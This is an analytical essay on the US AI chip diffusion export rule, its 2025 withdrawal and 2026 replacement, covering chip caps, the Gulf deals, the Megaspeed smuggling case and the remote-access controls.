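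The table shows how many shell companies a smuggler would need to collect 50,000 H100-equivalents, the size of the country cap, in one year.

| Year | Allowance under the rule | Shell companies needed | Proposed allowance | Shell companies needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,700 | 30 | 300 | 167 |
| 2 | 1,700 | 30 | 600 | 84 |
| 3 | 1,700 | 30 | 1,200 | 42 |
| 4 | 1,700 | 30 | 2,400 | 21 |

The proposal is much stricter than the rule at first but looser by the fourth year, since the rule had no scheduled increase. Over the four years, a company could buy 4,500 H100-equivalents without a license under the proposal and 6,800 under the rule.

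The increase is easier to defend when compared with the growth of the largest clusters. BIS's limits for national validated end users rose eightfold between the start of 2025 and the start of 2027. The proposed allowance would take three years to grow eightfold, so it would shrink relative to a large cluster. Even 2,400 H100s would need more than three years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The danger is that many companies could pool their chips, and in the fourth year that danger would be greater than under the original rule.

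A lower allowance would also mean more licenses. Suppose fifty companies in one country each want 1,000 H100-equivalents a year. Under the rule, they could buy them all without a license, and none would count toward the country cap. Under the proposal, each company would need a license for 700 in the first year. Those 35,000 H100-equivalents would use 70 percent of a cap that has to last three years. The extra licenses would also add work for officials whom the authors considered overstretched.

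### Dropping the 7 percent limit

Finally, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy proposed keeping the overall limits but dropping the one that stopped a cloud provider with universal status from putting more than 7 percent of its AI computing power in a single tier two country. They thought the 7 percent limit added little to national security, given the 25 percent limit for all of tier two and the security conditions, and they thought companies should choose where to build.

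Suppose 7 percent of a provider's chips is 320,000 H100-equivalents, the most that BIS would have allowed a national validated end user in 2027. The provider then has about 4.6 million in total, and without the 7 percent limit it could put 25 percent of them, or about 1.1 million, in the United Arab Emirates. BIS had set the 320,000 limit about a year behind the frontier, and its limits nearly tripled each year, which suggests a frontier cluster of roughly 900,000. A single tier two country could therefore host enough chips to train a frontier model, which BIS had wanted to prevent.

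The 7 percent limit was already weaker than it looked, because it applied to each provider separately. Three providers of this size could together have put 960,000 H100-equivalents in the same country.

The rule's other safeguards, including its limits on training models and storing weights, would also have remained. BIS could audit a provider's records and data centers. A provider had to give 180 days' notice before sending chips to a new data center and 60 days' before moving chips between countries. BIS could respond by requiring a license or adding conditions, so it could have stopped a worrying concentration of chips before it happened. These measures probably do more against smuggling and unauthorized training than the 7 percent limit did.

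The conditions do less against seizure, because they bind the provider, and a government that took over a data center could ignore them. BIS required validated end users to have procedures to prevent the seizure of chips, but a company can't do much to resist a government on its own territory. BIS could revoke the provider's status, but that would only stop new deliveries. Winter-Levy had described this danger in 2024 with the example of the Suez Canal, and he and Phillips-Robins mention it in May as a reason that some people want a monopoly. They don't return to it when they propose dropping the limit. They could have kept the limit only for countries where a seizure was plausible, and let providers build freely in the rest of the middle group.

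## What followed the withdrawal, and were the warnings right?

The Commerce Department announced on May 13, 2025 that it was rescinding the diffusion rule, and gave reasons that companies and foreign governments had been pressing for months. According to BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the rule would have stifled American innovation, loaded companies with paperwork, and hurt relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The last objection is close to Harithas's complaint about the ranking. Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told officials not to enforce the rule. The department promised to publish a formal repeal and, later, a replacement.

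BIS issued three pieces of guidance the same day. One advised companies on spotting diversion, and another warned them about letting American chips be used to train or run Chinese AI models. The third, listed in the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), applied General Prohibition 10 to advanced Chinese chips. That provision forbids knowingly dealing in goods involved in an export violation, and BIS warned that Huawei's Ascend chips might fall under it. The guidance interpreted existing law and did not replace the tiers.

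### Eighteen months without a repeal

An agency has to publish a new regulation to cancel an old one; a press release isn't enough. Commerce took a year and a half to do that. On February 26, 2026, it sent a draft to the White House office that reviews regulations, then withdrew it about two weeks later. The draft was meant to repeal parts of the diffusion rule and create "a more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI abroad, according to the official plan quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

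That spring, lawyers at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the diffusion rule was still legally in effect. They also found that Commerce's refusal to enforce it was itself a rule that should have been submitted to Congress. Commerce replied that it had only told the public how it meant to use its discretion. GAO disagreed because the refusal was final, applied to everyone and suspended companies' obligations.

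This left companies with a legal risk. The law firm Pillsbury pointed out that the government has five years to bring a case under the export control law. A company that relied on the press release had good reason to expect leniency from the Trump administration but less reason to expect it from the next one.

The way the administration withdrew the rule also caused confusion about older controls. Since 2023, sellers have needed a license to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world. BIS had to confirm on May 31, 2026 that this requirement still applied, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A prompt formal repeal could have prevented the confusion.

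The repeal finally came on November 19, 2026, as part of an interim rule on remote access to chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the interim rule removed most of the diffusion rule, including the control on model weights. BIS kept the worldwide reach of its controls on chips made abroad with American technology, as well as an exception for chip manufacturing. It restored the earlier license requirements by country and extended them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters or an American parent don't need a license in those five countries, but the seller must report the transaction.

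This is narrower than the replacement BIS had promised, since it contains no general framework for sharing AI technology. It is much closer to the May 2025 plan to combine older controls with measures for a few smuggling hotspots, which Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had called reasonable in the short term. But the administration took eighteen months to carry out that plan, and in the meantime a buyer in Malaysia that wasn't Chinese-owned could in practice import as many chips as it could pay for.

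### The rule as a yardstick for the Gulf deals

Trump was in the Gulf the week of the withdrawal, and his administration signed several agreements to give countries there more American chips. *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, May 16, 2025) used the limits in the abandoned rule to judge how large a deal was safe. They thought tens of thousands of chips over two or three years would be a manageable risk. If Saudi or Emirati companies could acquire more than about 400,000 H100-equivalents in two years, they would be on track to build frontier-scale data centers. A single company with more than a million by 2027 could have enough for the largest training cluster in the world.

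The table compares these levels with the deals and the largest American cluster of the time. It uses the authors' estimate that one Nvidia GB200 chip performs like 2.5 H100s.

| Quantity | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| First phase of the Saudi deal (18,000 chips) | 45,000 |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 |
| xAI's largest data center, May 2025 | 200,000 |
| National validated end user, 2027 | 320,000 |
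| Warning level for Gulf companies over two years | 400,000 |
| Reported proposal for G42, by 2027 | more than 1,000,000 |
| xAI's plan for the same site (1 million GB200s) | 2,500,000 |

The Saudi buyer was Humain, a new state-backed AI company. Its 18,000 chips would have used 90 percent of the country cap, leaving other Saudi companies about 5,000 H100-equivalents for almost three years. If the chips were Nvidia's newer GB300s, the order would have exceeded the cap, because the rule would have counted them as roughly 69,000 H100s, based on Harithas's figures. Humain could have avoided the cap by qualifying as a national validated end user, whose limit was already about 80,000 in the third quarter of 2025. So the diffusion rule would probably have allowed this purchase too, but only after Humain and perhaps the Saudi government accepted its conditions.

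Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy accepted that even this small a number of chips could do harm. El Capitan, the American supercomputer that simulates nuclear weapons, runs on 44,000 AMD chips. But they thought restricting such small quantities was impractical, because so many people can already rent that much computing power remotely.

The proposal for G42 was far larger, at more than three times the most the rule would have allowed one company in 2027. The comparison with the world's largest cluster is less certain than the authors make it sound. The proposed million H100-equivalents was five times what xAI had in May 2025 but well under half of what xAI planned to build. The proposal would still have put a state-backed Emirati company roughly at the frontier, whereas BIS had tried to keep it a year behind.

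The authors also wanted the chips to go to several competing companies rather than one national champion. If a few companies were to get very large shipments, the authors wanted them to be American subsidiaries or joint ventures between American firms. A government might still pool the chips, but they argued that nationalizing and combining separate data centers would be difficult. This partly answers the worry about seizure that they had left open a week earlier when they proposed dropping the 7 percent limit. The difficulty would hinder a government that wants to train a huge model more than one that wants to steal a model's weights, because the second needs only the data center where the weights are stored.

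Their security conditions, such as removing Huawei equipment, resemble those for national validated status. The first thing they wanted in return for access was again an end to Gulf investment in Chinese AI and chip companies. They also suggested asking for an end to joint military exercises with China.

### The case for selling more

The administration believed that spreading American technology would benefit the country more than rationing it. Kessler promised to share it with "trusted foreign countries" while keeping it from adversaries. According to Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for exporting the full range of AI technology, from chips to applications, to any country willing to join an American AI alliance. In the Gulf, officials also pointed to promises of hundreds of billions of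 dollars of investment in the United States.

Much of this is the diffusion strategy that Winter-Levy had described in 2024, and the Gulf is a good place to try it. The region has money and energy, and the United States was short of electricity for data centers. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy also estimate that chips last only three to five years, so a customer that builds on American chips remains dependent on them. If a buyer breaks its promises, Washington can refuse to sell it replacements. That threat is useful against gradual cheating, but it would do less to stop a government from seizing a data center if it expected a decisive breakthrough within months.

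The investment promises are the weakest part of the administration's case. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warned that investment totals like these often include projects already under way and tend to prove smaller when examined. A chip delivered in 2026 benefits the buyer for certain, while the investment promised in return may be years away or may have been planned anyway.

Winter-Levy himself wrote about export promotion in a July 2025 article with Marianne Lu. Promoting exports was already part of his case for the rule and of his proposal to drop the 7 percent limit. He took a consistent position on the Gulf deals. He and Phillips-Robins wrote that smart agreements could open markets and win over undecided countries, but they objected to selling so much to one company that frontier development might move abroad.

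The first approvals were slower and smaller than reported in May 2025. In November 2025, six months after the deals, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 GB300s each if they met security and reporting requirements. At the diffusion rule's conversion rate, that is about 135,000 H100-equivalents per company, a third more than the rule would have let a national validated end user hold at the end of 2025. Together the approvals came to about 270,000, below the level the authors had warned about. The pace may have picked up later, because a July 2026 BIS rule gave the United Arab Emirates more favorable treatment.

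Chip numbers alone can't show whether the terms were lopsided, but they do show that Washington kept its leverage in the Gulf without the rule. Companies there had needed licenses since 2023 and still did. In the Gulf, the administration gave up a published ceiling and standard conditions that applied to every buyer. It gave up more in Southeast Asia, because most buyers there faced no other license requirement.

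### Did smuggling move to new countries?

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy expected new controls in Southeast Asia to push smugglers toward places like India or Latin America. Washington didn't add those controls until November 2026, so until then smugglers had little reason to leave. The five countries listed include Brazil but not India. Brazil's inclusion suggests that BIS was already worried about Latin America, but a listing based on risk doesn't prove that smugglers had moved there.

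The best-known case of suspected chip smuggling began long before the withdrawal. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, a Council on Foreign Relations article, describes the history of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. In November 2023, three weeks after the United States blocked sales to Chinese-headquartered companies worldwide, a newly created Singapore entity took over Megaspeed. Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider four days later. Megaspeed had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, but it won a commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba, borrowed heavily, and bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. Sellers didn't need a license because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper.

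The scheme started eighteen months before the withdrawal, so the withdrawal can't have caused it, but it may have let the purchases continue. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, a month after the rule would have taken full effect, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it.

Under the rule, Megaspeed could have bought about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a license. If a chip costs $40,000, a $2 billion order is 50,000 chips, almost thirty times that allowance. Four federal departments would have reviewed orders that large, and their officials could have asked how a company with little money and no track record had financed them. They might still have missed the warning signs, since BIS would have presumed approval for a Singaporean buyer until Singapore reached its cap of 50,000 H100-equivalents. The cap would then have limited the damage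 there, although the company could have tried again through data centers in neighboring countries.

The size of the loss is still unknown. McGuire writes that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wouldn't tell senators in December 2026 how many chips had gone to Megaspeed. Huang testified that he hadn't known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting them. Without the number of chips, nobody can say how much of the smuggling took place after May 2025, when the rule might have reduced it.

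The episode does support the more general warning that repeal without a replacement would leave gaps. According to *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026), the November rule was the administration's first policy response to the Nvidia scandal. Officials had identified the problem in Malaysia and Thailand before they withdrew the diffusion rule, but they didn't add license requirements there until the problem had become a public embarrassment.

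### Chinese companies that rent

Chinese companies can rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network is not an export, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. A data center in Malaysia could therefore serve Chinese customers with chips that could not legally be shipped to them. The withdrawal didn't create this gap, which is older than the chip controls, but the diffusion rule would have narrowed it by requiring companies that used its main exemptions to keep Chinese customers from training the most advanced models on their chips.

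BIS (2026) presented the November rule as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. In its press release, BIS credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which is unusual for an export regulation. Sellers now need a license for advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the data center using them will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed state.

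BIS set the threshold at 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100-equivalents at the rate used for the country cap. A cluster that size, running at 40 percent of its theoretical speed, would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. BIS adds up the computing power of linked data centers, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by spreading a Chinese customer's work across several networked sites. The rule also covers a data center that takes on such customers after it has received its chips.

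This is much stricter than what Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy proposed for the Gulf in May 2025. They wanted to stop Chinese customers from training advanced models remotely and from using the chips for military or intelligence work. For other purposes, they preferred to let Chinese companies keep renting the chips so that they would stay dependent on foreign cloud services. The November rule has an exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products a user sees, but its general limit is based on quantity, not purpose. Quantity is easier to check than a customer's intentions, but the limit gives large Chinese companies with ordinary commercial uses for AI a stronger reason to buy from Huawei.

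As of December 2026, the effects were still to come. Data centers that already served Chinese companies had 90 days from November 19 to get a license or "face future export restrictions", and BIS was taking comments until January.

### Did licensing stall?

Miller Chevalier reports that BIS processed license applications more slowly in 2025 and the first half of 2026, and attributes this partly to staff turnover and a long government shutdown. The slowdown did not come from the flood of applications that Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had feared from country-by-country bargaining, because the administration never imposed the worldwide license requirement that would have caused it.

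The slowdown would probably have happened with the diffusion rule in force, and it would have done more harm because companies in dozens more countries would have been waiting for the same officials. It therefore counts against both the rule and its repeal. Winter-Levy had acknowledged in January that the system needed competent administration, and in 2025 BIS was losing experienced people. However, Congress raised BIS's enforcement budget by $44 million for the 2026 fiscal year.

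The warning about hasty bargains was more accurate, though the bargaining was with China. In September 2025, BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm in which they held at least a half stake, which would have made it harder to avoid the restrictions by using subsidiaries. Less than two months later, it suspended the extension until November 2026 because of trade talks with Beijing. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for some chip exports to China with case-by-case review. Neither decision depended on withdrawing the diffusion rule, which had not changed the policy of refusing such exports to China.

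### Did China export AI chips in quantity?

The companies that opposed the rule predicted that its caps would send customers to Huawei. No one can test that prediction directly, because the caps never took effect and most countries could still buy American chips. Winter-Levy's reply depended on China having few advanced chips to sell, which can be tested.

The evidence favors him on that point. By the estimates Feith cites, Huawei made so few chips in 2026 that exporting all of them would have replaced only a small part of American companies' foreign sales. Chinese companies were also renting American chips in Southeast Asia and, if the suspicions about Megaspeed are correct, smuggling them. They would have had less reason to do either if Huawei had been making more chips than China could use.

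This doesn't prove that countries under a cap would have stayed with American suppliers for long. Their decisions would have depended on what they expected China to be able to sell in 2028 or 2030, and that depends mainly on chipmaking equipment. McGuire expected Congress to pass the MATCH Act by the end of 2026. The bill would ban sales of all of ASML's immersion lithography machines to China. Such a ban would probably do more to prolong China's shortage than either keeping or repealing the diffusion rule.
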